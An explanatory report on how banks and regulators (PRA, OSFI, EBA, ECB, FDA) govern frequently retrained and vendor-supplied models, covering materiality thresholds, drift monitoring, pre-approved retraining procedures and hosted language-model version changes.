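In October 2025, the PRA told firms that tracking cumulative non-material changes was a practical way to stop a model from drifting without oversight. It warned that models that recalibrate themselves can quickly exceed the risk the bank accepted when it validated them. This advice came in discussion slides and did not change the principles. Still, a bank can close the quarterly loophole by measuring how far each new version has moved from the last validated one. The comparison brings back some of the cost that firms complained about, but scoring 10,000 saved applications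 costs much less than repeating a full set of performance tests.

### OSFI's answer on self-learning models

When OSFI consulted on its guideline, Canadian firms asked how they could meet the requirement to approve modifications for self-learning models "that are always changing". OSFI replied that institutions should set internal criteria for determining when a self-learning model has materially changed. It also removed references to a circular model lifecycle after firms complained that the lifecycle left no room for dynamic recalibration.

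The firms had reason to ask, because every retraining changes a model's parameters, and under E-23 that is enough to prompt a review. OSFI also told firms that they should get approval before implementing a model change. A fraud model that learned from each payment would therefore need review and approval continually. The reply on self-learning models makes the guideline workable by focusing on material changes.

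OSFI asks for written criteria but does not settle what the bank should compare each version with. A Canadian bank could meet that request with a trigger of 5% against the previous version, and its loan model could still drift by 19.6% over several versions without reaching the trigger. Other parts of the guideline would limit the damage. OSFI expects scheduled reviews, at intervals that depend on the model's risk, and processes for handling the greater potential for drift in AI models. A reviewer who compared this year's loan model with last year's would find the rise, but the bank would have been using the drifting versions for months.

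American banks also have to define a material change for themselves, because SR 26-2 sets no figure.

### Changes to capital models in the EU

Suppose the bank also uses the loan model to calculate its capital requirements. The EU has much more specific rules for capital models. These rules are based on changes in risk-weighted assets, which are the sum of the bank's loans, each multiplied by a weight for its risk. Capital requirements are a percentage of this sum, so a model change that lowers the sum lets the bank hold less capital.

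On 30 March 2026, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed banking rules for the EU, sent the European Commission a revision of the 2014 regulation on model changes. The revision, *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026), sorts changes to credit-risk models into three categories. It takes effect only after the Commission adopts and publishes it.

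| What the bank must do | Fall in risk-weighted assets | Changes that qualify whatever the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Get the supervisor's approval first | At least 1.5% of the whole group's total for credit risk, or at least 15% for the loans the model covers | A switch from a simple linear model to a complex one such as a random forest; a fundamental change in how the model ranks borrowers |
| Notify the supervisor two months before | At least 5% for the loans the model covers | Changed inputs or weights; refitting on new data beyond the yearly addition of the latest observations |
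| Notify the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year | No minimum | All other changes to the model |

Which of the two approval thresholds a model reaches first depends on how much of the bank's risk-weighted assets it covers. Suppose a bank has €20 billion of risk-weighted assets, of which the loan model covers €600 million and a mortgage model €8 billion. The 1.5% threshold, measured against the bank's total, is a fall of €300 million. The loan model reaches the 15% threshold first, at a fall of €90 million. The mortgage model reaches the €300 million threshold first, at a fall of only 3.75% in its own risk-weighted assets.

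The EBA states that refitting a model is a change even if the only reason is new data. Using an existing model to rate new borrowers is not a change. Banks had asked for lighter treatment of routine updates, and some warned that the rules might deter them from developing machine-learning models. The EBA replied that the law requires banks to notify supervisors of all changes. A bank must therefore report any retraining of a capital model, however small the effect, although the supervisor may not hear about it for up to a year.

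It is less clear which kind of notice monthly retraining needs. In its replies to banks, the EBA treats recalibration on the latest observations as a change that banks report afterwards. But twelve updates a year arguably go beyond the "annual inclusion" of new data in the draft rules, and retraining a tree-based model usually changes the weight of its inputs. Both would require advance notice. When in doubt, a bank must choose the stricter category, so the loan model in use would always be at least two months behind the newest version.

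The drift in the worked example would not trigger the numerical thresholds, because they apply only to falls in risk-weighted assets and a rising default rate normally increases those assets. The same drift downward would not trigger them either. If each retraining lowered the average prediction by 1.5% of its value, the prediction would fall by 16.6% over twelve rounds. Under the EU's capital formula for ordinary consumer loans, risk-weighted assets would then be only about 2% lower for a portfolio in which every loan started with a predicted default rate of 4.0%. The fall is so small partly because, in the formula, the defaults of safer borrowers are more closely tied to the state of the economy.

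Under the draft, a bank may not split one material change into several smaller ones, and it must assess modifications "of the same nature" together. If a change takes more than a year to implement, the bank may split it under a phased plan that it reports to the supervisor. Twelve retrainings of one model look like modifications of the same nature, but the EBA's example is a new method that a bank applies first to some types of collateral and then to others. A bank that retrained its model twelve times could argue that it never planned a single change and so had nothing to split.

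The EBA requires approval for a change that fundamentally alters how a model ranks borrowers or distributes them across risk grades, even if the total stays the same. Each bank chooses how to measure such a change and what limit to set. For changes to the definition of default, the EBA specifies the measure but not the limit. The bank counts the loans whose status changes in either direction and divides by the number of defaults before the change. If a bank starts with 4,000 defaults, and 100 loans become defaults while 100 others stop being defaults, the total remains 4,000 but the measure is 200 ÷ 4,000, or 5%.

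The EBA is also sceptical of frequent retraining. It thinks credit risk should not change often, so a credit model's parameters should generally be stable. A break in the economy, the bank's processes or the data might justify an update, and a bank that updates often should analyse why it needs to. This is partly because EU rules tie the default estimates used for capital to a long-run average. A model that follows each month's data may therefore suit lending decisions but be a poor basis for capital.

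The ECB, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025) reports that the ECB wants these models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. According to the consultancy Management Solutions' *Guide to internal models*, the ECB expects more validation of these models because it considers machine learning to make a model more complex and material. It also expects banks to account for the risks of machine learning in how they manage model changes.

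A bank could reasonably apply the ECB's test of complexity to retraining too. It could score the same loans with the January version and the later monthly versions, then compare both sets of predictions with the defaults a year later. If the January version did about as well, the bank would be managing twelve changes a year for little benefit.

The EU makes a similar distinction for market risk models. A regulation the Commission adopted in July 2025 separates material changes, which need approval, from other changes, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation on RTS specifying the conditions for assessing the materiality* (2025).

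### Fixed thresholds or the bank's own criteria

With a fixed threshold, every bank faces the same test, a supervisor can check the arithmetic, and a bank's lending business cannot press for a higher threshold when a review would delay a new version of the model.

But a fixed threshold works only if it measures the right thing. The EU's thresholds detect changes that reduce capital, bank supervisors' main concern, but they are of little use for detecting changes in who gets a loan. When the EBA considered relying on numerical thresholds alone, it estimated that about 70% of the changes that had needed approval over the previous three years would no longer have needed it. That share may be different in future, because those years overlapped with an EU-wide programme to repair capital models. The EBA rejected the idea, partly because the effects of a redesigned model may not appear until a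 different stage of the business cycle. It also decided against lower thresholds, which it expected to produce mostly false alarms.

Requiring approval for too many changes also creates risk, because a bank waiting to replace a faulty model remains exposed to its errors. Banks told the EBA that supervisors had sometimes taken several years to approve a change, and the EBA accepted that delays were holding back improvements to models. The 2026 revision therefore moves many changes from approval to notification.

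A bank that sets its own criteria can fit them to each model. For the loan model, it might count the lending decisions that change, while for a fraud model it might count the frauds that the old version caught and the new one misses. But some banks asked the EBA to set a common limit for changes to the definition of default. The EBA declined because models, portfolios and practices vary too much.

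In the worked example, the choice of baseline matters more than the size of the threshold. A 2% trigger measured against the previous version never fires, while a 15% trigger measured against the last validated version fires at the tenth round. A supervisor could therefore require banks to measure change from the last validated version but let each bank choose measures and limits that suit its models. The PRA's rule on accumulated change comes closest to this but does not specify the baseline.

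Such a rule would also have to specify when the baseline may move. If a bank could reset the baseline each month with a brief sign-off, it would again be comparing each new version only with the previous one. The baseline should move only after the validators have compared the new version with the old one on actual outcomes, where available, and the approver has accepted the result. Approving the retraining procedure in advance can reduce the number of these reviews, but the bank still needs to limit how far retraining can move the model from the version the validators examined.

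## Monitoring and approval under frequent retraining

Suppose a bank has 40 models and retrains each of them every month, and a full review takes one validator six weeks. Reviewing every new version would take 40 × 12 × 6 = 2,880 weeks of work a year, or about 63 people working 46 weeks each. Even with 63 validators, a six-week review of the January version would end after the February version was ready.

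More staff would not make outcomes arrive sooner. The loan model is on its thirteenth version when the first version's earliest 12-month outcomes arrive, so outcomes analysis always evaluates a version that the bank has already retired. A longer prediction period widens the gap. *Credit Scores* (2024) predicts default over eight quarters, so its predictions for the second quarter of 2008 had to come from a model trained on data from the second quarter of 2006, before the financial crisis.

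Results from retired versions are still useful, because the current version comes from the same data sources, code and settings. If ten of the last twelve versions predicted too few defaults, the next one may well do the same, although a single bad year for borrowers could also explain that pattern.

### Signs that appear before the outcomes

The bank can get an earlier warning from payments that borrowers miss soon after taking out a loan. Suppose 2% of borrowers usually miss a payment in their first three months. Among 4,000 loans opened in one month, the bank would expect 80 borrowers to miss one, and normal chance variation would usually put the number between 63 and 97. If 115 do, something has probably changed, and the bank has that warning nine months before the 12-month outcomes arrive.

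The account summaries don't involve that wait, because a validator can compare a summary with the account on the day the language model writes it. If the bank grades 100 random summaries a week and finds no errors, in three weeks it will have the roughly 300 clean cases it needs to confirm an error rate below 1%. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm.

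For the loan model, the bank can also check whether its borrowers still resemble those in the training data. The usual measure is the population stability index, which compares the share of borrowers in each group now with the share when the developers built the model:

index = sum over all groups of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Suppose the bank sorts its approved borrowers into three bands by their predicted chance of default.

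| Predicted chance of default | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4% | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| 4% to 5% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 5% to 6% | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

Banks commonly treat a population stability index below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and anything higher as a substantial change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) attributes these cut-offs to earlier work by Lewis. They are rules of thumb that don't depend on how many borrowers or groups the bank is comparing.

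That omission matters. With 4,000 borrowers in three bands and an unchanged population, the index would exceed 0.0015 by chance only about one time in twenty. A value of 0.063 is therefore overwhelming evidence that the mix of borrowers has changed. With 100 borrowers in ten bands, the index would exceed 0.1 about a third of the time even if the population had not changed.

Statistical tests have the opposite fault in large samples, where they can flag changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, though few bankers would care about the difference.

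The researchers propose measures that do not depend on sample size. One is a weighted average of the change in each group, which counts as practically significant above 0.1. It is 0.15 for the borrowers in the table, so the shift is important by this rule but not by Lewis's. Another measure is the overlap between the two sets of shares, here 40% + 30% + 20% = 90%. A manager can understand that figure without knowing statistics, but still has to decide whether 90% is good enough.

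Under monthly retraining, the index can rise because the borrowers have changed or because the trees have, since the bands depend on the model's predictions. The bank can separate the two causes by also scoring each month's borrowers with the last validated version. It should take the expected shares from that version too. If one borrower in a hundred moves from the safest band to the riskiest each month, the index never exceeds 0.0007 when measured against the previous month, but passes 0.1 in the thirteenth month when measured against the original shares.

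### A calm index and a failing model

The index measures only how borrowers are distributed across the bands. Suppose the bank makes 10,000 loans, and each of the three bands holds exactly its expected share. If rents then rise sharply and borrowers in every band default 50% more often than the model predicted, the index will not change.

| Predicted chance of default | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
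|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4% | 5,000 | 150 | 225 |
| 4% to 5% | 3,000 | 138 | 207 |
| 5% to 6% | 2,000 | 112 | 168 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 600 |

The index is zero throughout. At a 60% loss on each $8,000 loan, the 200 unexpected defaults cost the bank $960,000. The count of early missed payments would probably have given some warning.

Two shifts in the inputs can also cancel each other out. If new borrowers have higher debts but also longer records of paying on time, the model's predictions for them may fall into the same bands as before. The bank should therefore calculate the index for important inputs as well as for the predictions.

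The index can also raise a false alarm. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new lender that checks everybody's credit file before a marketing campaign. Each check adds an enquiry to the file. A model that treats recent enquiries as a warning sign then rates everyone as riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. A high index is a reason to investigate before retraining, since retraining immediately could be a mistake.

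### How often to check, and what to do when a check fails

In an October 2025 discussion with firms about its review of AI models, the PRA said that most of their policies set no numerical limits on performance and that the firms did not monitor AI and machine-learning models often enough. Checks every six months may be too infrequent for a model that recalibrates itself. For the loan model, such checks would cover two of the year's twelve versions.

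The PRA suggested clear numerical triggers for revalidating a model. It also warned that an AI model might deteriorate so abruptly that the firm has little time to repair it. It said firms should therefore consider approving a fallback model in advance, or developing a challenger, a rival to compare with the current model. "In extremis", they might need a kill switch to take a model out of use at once.

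A kill switch is of limited use without a fallback. If the bank receives 10,000 applications a month, or about 455 each working day, and a loan officer can assess 20 a day by hand, the bank would need 23 officers to replace the model. If it keeps the old scorecard ready, it can continue lending the same afternoon, though with somewhat worse decisions.

The fallback needs monitoring too. The old scorecard may rely on the same credit bureau field whose failure stopped the loan model, or its predictions may be three years out of date. The bank can check for both problems by scoring a sample of applications with it every month. OSFI expects firms to plan for a model deteriorating, failing or being unavailable, with procedures for escalating each problem.

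The trigger also has to allow for random variation. If the bank usually approves 60% of its 455 daily applications, chance alone seldom moves the daily rate by more than 7 percentage points. A 10-point limit would rarely stop the model when nothing was wrong, but would catch a fault that made almost every applicant look safe.

In the same discussion, the PRA attributed deteriorating performance to poor testing during development, which is too sweeping. In the example of the rising rents, better tests on past loans might have shown that the model was sensitive to a downturn, but they could not have prevented the downturn.

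### Approving the procedure in advance

The bank can avoid most of the 2,880 weeks of review if its validators approve the retraining procedure instead of each version. They decide beforehand what may change, by how much, and which tests a new version must pass. A version that meets these conditions goes into use without a full review. The limits below are invented examples for the loan model.

| Part of the procedure | What the validators approve |
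|---|---|
| Data | The same sources and exclusions; a 24-month window that moves by one month; between 90,000 and 110,000 loans |
| Inputs and settings | The same 300 inputs, training code and hyperparameters |
| Accuracy | On 20,000 held-back loans, predicted defaults within 10% of recorded ones, and a ranking of borrowers no worse than the current version's |
| Movement | On 10,000 saved applications, an average prediction within 5% of the last validated version's, and no more than 300 changed decisions |
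| Staged release | A week of scoring applications without deciding them, a week of deciding 10% of them, then all of them |
| Rollback | Return to the previous version if the daily approval rate moves by more than 10 percentage points |
| Full review | Every 12 months, or after two failed retrainings within six months |

Suppose each model gets one full review a year, which still takes six weeks, a validator spends half a day on each set of automated results, and one retraining in ten fails and takes a week to investigate. The 40 models then need 240 + 48 + 48 = 336 weeks of work a year, which requires between seven and eight people instead of 63.

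The accuracy test is fair only if the bank holds back the same loans from every version. If it held back a new random 20% of the loans each month, the current version would have trained on about three-quarters of the loans in the new version's test. The current version would look better than it is, and the bank might reject a good replacement.

For a loan model, the more informative stage of the release is the week when the new version scores applications but its scores aren't used for decisions. Both versions score the same applicants, so staff can see every decision that would change. Using the new version for 10% of decisions puts money at risk but reveals little more, because no defaults will appear for months. It mainly helps staff find technical faults in the live system. A small live trial is much more useful for a card-fraud model, because customers may report a bad payment within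 days.

### One retraining, with a failed test

On 1 March 2027, the retraining job fits 400 new trees. The number of loans, the inputs and the settings are all within the limits. The new version predicts 915 defaults on the held-back loans, close to the 920 recorded, so it passes the accuracy test.

It then fails the movement test because its average prediction for the saved applications is 4.6%, which is 15% higher than the last validated version's 4.0%. The February version stays in use, and the testing program alerts the model owner and a validator.

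The validator discovers that the bank moved its repayment ledger to new software in February. The software lost the closing dates of about 600 loans that borrowers had repaid early, so the training code counted them as defaults when the payments stopped. The accuracy test could not reveal this because the loans held back for testing contained the same error.

After the technology staff restore the dates, the job runs again. The average prediction is now 4.05%, and 180 decisions change, so the new version passes. It scores applications alongside the February version for a week, then decides 10% of them for another week. It takes over on 15 March if the trial started on the day of the first run, or a few days later if the repair took longer.

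The bank needs a rule for when the developers may try again after a version fails. Suppose they could change the random seed after every failure, and each bad version had a 10% chance of passing by luck. In ten attempts, they would have a 65% chance of at least one bad version passing.

### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same problem with medical-device software that manufacturers want to retrain. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead have the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and then make the planned changes without a new authorisation.

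The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan in which the manufacturer lists the intended changes, explains how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. A plan to "improve the model" would be too vague, but one to reduce false alarms without losing more than a stated amount of sensitivity could qualify.

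Bank supervisors have not specified which baseline to use, but the FDA wants each new version of a device tested against both the original and the last modified version. The manufacturer also has to describe the cumulative effect of all planned changes. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, adds that the manufacturer must verify that a change does not worsen anything it was not meant to affect. For the loan model, that would mean checking predictions for renters even when the developers only wanted to improve predictions for homeowners.

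The FDA also limits repeated attempts. If a manufacturer cannot resolve a new version's test failure, it must record the failure and leave the change out. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan itself. Under a rule like this, the bank could rerun its March retraining after repairing the ledger, but could not keep changing the seed.

A plan for retraining does not automatically cover every improvement that results. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a manufacturer retrains software that detects when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable, and the new version can predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new authorisation to advertise this ability because its plan included no tests of prediction. Similarly, a bank might find that its retrained loan model also predicts which customers will repay early. It should validate that use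 separately before the marketing department relies on it.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the original device's accuracy targets on patients whose data the developers had not used for training. It also had to perform no worse than the previous version in each subgroup.

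Experience with these plans is still limited. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 such devices the agency authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a plan. In November 2024, an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive. The plans are therefore better evidence for updates that people release one at a time than for models that update themselves.

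The approach is weaker in a bank, partly because the bank has to wait a year to learn whether a new borrower defaults. A developer of medical software can often test a new version against the right answer immediately, for example by having radiologists check whether a feeding tube is in the correct place on an X-ray.

The other difference is who approves the plan. A manufacturer that wants looser limits generally has to go back to the FDA, and a device that departs from its plan may be illegal to sell. A bank's own committee can raise the limit on changed decisions from 300 to 600 at its next meeting. The bank should treat any change to the limits as a change to the approved procedure and give it the same independent review.

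### Failures that nobody foresaw

The March retraining partly answers the objection that validators who approve a procedure in advance can write tests only for failures they have thought of. Nobody had thought of the missing closing dates, but the movement test measured their effect on the predictions and would have detected the same effect from any other cause.

Such a test misses failures that don't change the predictions. When rents rise and borrowers default more often, a version trained on loans from before the rise will make much the same predictions as its predecessor. It will pass every test in the table while becoming less accurate each month. The PRA similarly notes that routine testing often assumes stationarity, the condition that patterns in the data stay the same over time.

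A limit on movement can even keep a bad model in use. Suppose a recession raises the true default rate from 4% to 6%, and the outcomes reach the training data a year later. Retraining on them moves the predictions by far more than 5%, so the testing program rejects the new version, and the bank keeps underestimating its losses with the old one. A person should therefore review a failed movement test promptly and decide whether to approve the new version, adjust the predictions by hand or switch to the fallback. The Federal Reserve likewise mentions overlays, which are adjustments to a model's output, as one response when a model no longer performs as expected.

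A bank can supplement the fixed tests with language-model audits like those of Liu and Yang, although these are unproven on kinds of flaw that the prompt does not name. Auditing all 480 new versions a year would take about 128 hours of machine time, at 16 minutes each. The audits would produce more than 5,000 reports to check, at about 11 per audit.

The annual full review is still necessary because it is the only time someone reconsiders the tests. Validators can use it to identify problems from the past year that the automated tests did not detect, and add tests for them.

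### When a model shapes its own training data

A model that learns from the results of its own decisions can preserve a mistake, or create a new one.

Suppose the January 2027 version overestimates the risk of applicants who recently changed jobs, and the bank stops lending to them. The bank had been making 100 such loans a month, so the 24-month training window contains 2,400. Loans enter the training data only after 12 months, so the developers still have all 2,400 throughout 2027, and a later version might correct the error. After January 2028 the number falls by 100 a month, reaching zero by January 2030. From then on, the trees will score recent job changers like whichever other borrowers they resemble.

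The delay gives the bank time to act, but it also means that for the first year nothing in the training data shows that the bank has stopped lending to this group. A count of approvals by group would show it in the first month.

A different kind of feedback arises when the bank uses the predictions to decide how to treat the borrowers it accepts. Suppose it lends only $4,000, instead of the usual $8,000, to anyone with a predicted default rate between 5% and 6%. These borrowers would have defaulted at a rate of 5.6% on the larger loan, but default at 3.5% on the smaller one because the repayments are easier to manage. A year later, the retrained model predicts 3.5% for similar applicants, so the bank offers them $8,000. They default at 5.6%, which the bank discovers after another year.

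The training data are accurate, but they describe how people behave with smaller loans. Adding the loan size as an input would help only if some similar borrowers had received $8,000. The bank could give the standard loan to a small random sample of the group, much as it might approve a few applicants it would normally refuse in order to learn how they repay.

Fraud models can develop this problem much faster. Suppose a model blocks 1,000 card payments in a week, of which 300 are fraudulent. If the bank records every blocked payment as fraud, the next version learns that payments of this kind are always fraudulent, when the true rate is 30%. It then blocks more of them, and those blocks are also recorded as fraud and used for training. The bank should ask the cardholder about each blocked payment and record only confirmed cases as fraud.

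The automated tests in the approved procedure give little protection against this, because the loans held back for testing come from the same past decisions as the training loans.

### Whether frequent retraining improves a model

This effort is worthwhile only if frequent retraining improves the model. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) describes the usual expectation that more frequent retraining makes forecasts more accurate but also more expensive. The evidence for credit models is limited and does not clearly support monthly retraining.

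*A two-stage model for dealing with temporal degradation of credit scoring* (2014) tested training data from different periods to forecast defaults in 2011. Using all the data from 2009 and 2010 worked best, and the researchers concluded that the volume and variety of the data mattered most. Shifting the predictions towards the default rate they expected improved the results further. These results support a longer training window and regular recalibration, both of which are easier to validate than a model with 400 new trees.

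*Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) trained one version of its model on each quarter of 2004 and tested each version on data from eight quarters later. All four versions had an AUC between 0.924 and 0.926. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Two-year-old training data were evidently good enough to rank borrowers well in 2006, but the study did not compare a 2004 version with a newer one on the same borrowers, and the test data predate the financial crisis.

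Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether frequent retraining helps. *ML-Based Bidding Price Prediction for Pay-As-Bid Ancillary Services Markets* (2025) tested weekly and monthly retraining of bidding models for German reserve electricity auctions. Revenue hardly changed, and some models did slightly worse after retraining. The researchers thought this was because retraining added little new data. In *Prediction of GPU Failures Under Deep Learning Workloads* (2022), a model that predicted hardware failures did about as well when retrained every three days as when retrained daily, but its precision dropped significantly at intervals of five days or more.

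None of these studies covers card fraud. Fraudsters change their methods to avoid detection, and confirmed cases can reach the bank within days or weeks, so frequent retraining probably improves a fraud model more than a loan model.

Each monthly retraining of the loan model probably adds little, because moving the 24-month window forward by one month replaces only about 4% of the loans. The newest loans in the training data are 12 months old if the bank retrains every month, and up to 23 months old if it retrains once a year, a difference that could matter in a recession.

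The bank can check this on its own past data by comparing the predictions of monthly, quarterly and yearly versions with the defaults that followed. If quarterly versions predicted defaults as well as monthly ones, retraining all 40 models every quarter would cut the work of full reviews from 2,880 person-weeks a year to 960, or about 21 people, before any reduction from advance approval.

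## Models supplied and updated by vendors

A bank that builds its own loan model can look up the training data, restore an earlier version and postpone a retraining that fails its tests. If the bank buys the model instead, the supplier keeps the data, decides what each version contains and often decides when to replace it, although the bank still makes the lending decisions and bears the losses.

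### Three kinds of bought model

Terms vary between suppliers, but these arrangements are typical.

| | Credit score from a bureau | Fraud service that the supplier retrains | Language model reached over the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The supplier describes the borrowers but keeps the records | Payments from many banks, including this one | A broad description at most |
| Versions | Named versions, which the bank can often keep for years | Usually only the newest | Named or dated releases, until the supplier withdraws them |
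| Who decides when to change | Mostly the bank | The supplier | The bank, within the supplier's notice period |
| How soon the bank can check results | A year, when defaults are known | Days or weeks | The same day |

The credit score is the easiest to manage. Suppose the bureau reports that 2% of people in one score band default within a year. The bank has made 5,000 loans in that band, and 150 borrowers have defaulted within a year instead of the expected 100. The number would seldom exceed 120 by chance, so the score is too optimistic for this bank's customers. The bank can correct for that without seeing the formula, though it needs the bureau's help to find out why the score is too optimistic.

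Changes to the fraud service are harder to detect. Suppose it normally blocks 1,000 of the bank's 200,000 daily card payments, and one Wednesday it blocks 1,600. Either fraudsters have attacked or the supplier has installed a new version overnight. If the bank ran its own model, it could rescore Tuesday's payments using both versions. Because it buys the service, it can prepare in advance by sending the same 10,000 old payments through a test connection every night and checking for changes in their scores, which would show that the model has changed.

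Banks can also overlook models embedded in products they buy, because staff may not think of such a product as a model. UK Finance's *Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) SS1/23* points out that the British principles cover these models, including those in fraud-prevention software.

### The rules in three countries

SR 26-2 applies the American agencies' principles to vendor products, while accepting that a supplier may withhold its code, data or methodology. According to the Federal Reserve's text, sound practice includes understanding a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and comparing its output with what later happens. The bank's own staff or outsiders can validate the model. If the bank has the product customised, it should document and justify the adjustments.

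The agencies do not explain how well a bank can understand data it has never seen. An American bank also has little basis for insisting when a supplier refuses to answer questions, because departing from the guidance does not in itself bring supervisory criticism. It has even less basis for insisting on answers about the language model, because the guidance excludes generative AI.

British banks told the PRA that they could not always get the same documentation for a vendor model as for their own. The PRA agreed and acknowledged that suppliers are not obliged to disclose proprietary information. It accepted documentation detailed enough to validate the bank's own use of the model. For a credit score, that would include the population, the definition of default and the treatment of missing records, but probably not the exact weights.

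In SS1/23, the PRA also expects a bank to satisfy itself that the supplier's model has been validated to the bank's own internal standards, to check that the supplier's data and assumptions are relevant, and to monitor performance using its own outcomes. A supplier's list of benchmark scores would not meet the first expectation, because it does not show who challenged the model or what they found.

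Canada's E-23 guideline applies in full to vendor models. OSFI wants each one to have its own risk rating, so a Canadian subsidiary cannot simply copy the rating its foreign parent gave the same model. Reviews may also cover outside platforms, data and software libraries that developers used to build a model.

### What banks asked OSFI for

During the consultation on E-23, Canadian firms asked for several concessions on vendor models. OSFI published its answers with the final guideline.

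| Request | OSFI's answer |
|---|---|
| A grace period, so that firms could validate suppliers' updates after they go live | No grace period, but a firm may have an exceptions policy that allows "limited and specific applications" before validation is complete |
| An allowance for suppliers that will not share enough documentation | None; each firm must ensure that it gets adequate documentation |
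| Lighter development requirements for vendor models, with stricter review in return | No reduction |
| Recognition that proprietary methods and large, changing datasets are hard to validate | No exception; firms should have controls to assess whether the product responds appropriately |
| Clarity on a supplier that builds its product on another company's AI model | No specific rule; the review should include models that feed into the product, and the firm decides whether the risk suits its business |

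A bank may buy an account-summary tool from a software company that rents the language model from an AI laboratory. The bank then has no contract with the laboratory, and the software company may know little more about the training data than the bank does.

The exceptions policy is narrower than a grace period because it covers only limited applications. A bank could use it to let five credit officers try an updated summary tool for a month while validators finish their work. A fraud service that screens every card payment would be hard to describe as limited.

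### What EU law makes suppliers disclose

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2025, puts some of the burden on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other firms build into their own systems. Providers that released a model before then have until August 2027 to comply.

A provider must give firms that build on its model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. This documentation must cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters, and input and output formats. It must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how the provider selected and cleaned that data. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and publish a summary of the training content.

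These documents would help a validator write the model's inventory entry and judge whether account summaries are a suitable use. They would not show how often the language model omits a missed payment, because nobody has tested it on the bank's accounts. The provider may also withhold trade secrets, and a validator cannot check the data from a description of its source. The provider gives fuller technical documentation, including testing results, to the EU's AI Office on request, but not to customers.

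Article 53 also sets no minimum notice before a provider changes or withdraws a model. Providers of free, open-source models are largely exempt from the duty to document them for other firms, unless the models are powerful enough for the Act to treat them as a systemic risk. The bought credit score and the fraud service are not general-purpose models, so Article 53 does not cover them. The Act sets separate duties for credit scoring, which take effect later.

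### How much hosted models change

Documentation describes a model at one moment, but a supplier can later change the model without changing its name. Chen and colleagues found that the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially over several months, an early result that *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) cites as background. Those models are now outdated, but researchers have since found ways to monitor many services at once.

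*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), the largest of these studies, monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses where suppliers offer particular models) for more than four months. It used the logarithms of the probabilities that a language model gives to possible next words, which some suppliers disclose. The study sent short requests to the endpoints every hour and compared each day's probabilities with the previous day's, looking for changes larger than the usual variation.

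They identified 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, about 15% of those they watched. Two of the suppliers declined to give details when asked, though one said it makes changes regularly. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so publishing a model's parameters does not guarantee a stable service if someone else runs it. The results do not show that open-weight models change more often than others, since they may have made up most of the sample.

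A change in probabilities may also be harmless. If a supplier moves a model to different chips, the probabilities may shift slightly while the account summaries stay just as accurate. The study therefore measured how often services change, but not how often they get worse.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared the quality of output from several versions of Anthropic's Claude on programming tasks, in a small test graded by hand. Newer versions sometimes broke things that had worked before. Some failed tasks on processing lists of items, and one wrapped its answers in data that nobody had requested. At the bank, extra data like that could leave a blank space on the credit officer's screen, because the software expects the summary in a fixed format.

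In the same test, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected that the supplier had changed the model without announcing it. But language models often give different answers to the same request, so one pass and one failure are weak evidence of a change.

### Pinning a version until it disappears

The usual defence is to pin a version, which means requesting a specific dated release by name instead of the newest one. Pinning prevents the supplier from moving the bank to the next release without warning, but the configuration behind the name may still change. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) gives the example of gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which the supplier regards as the same model throughout, although its configuration today may differ from the one a customer evaluated.

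A pinned release also works only as long as the supplier keeps it available. Under Anthropic's *Model deprecations* policy, customers get at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, including the dated release from September 2025. Requests to the model have failed since 30 November.

Suppose the bank had validated its summaries on that release in August. It would have had 61 days to choose a replacement, adapt the prompt, test the result and get approval. If a borrower complained in January about a November summary, the bank could no longer run the old model, so its only evidence would be the saved summary and account details. Anthropic preserves the parameters of retired models and hopes to make them available again, but it has not set a date.

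A vendor can also remove a setting. Banks that want repeatable summaries often set the temperature to 0. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026 and advises customers to guide the model through the prompt instead. A bank that recorded "temperature 0" as part of its approved version cannot use that setting in the new interface.

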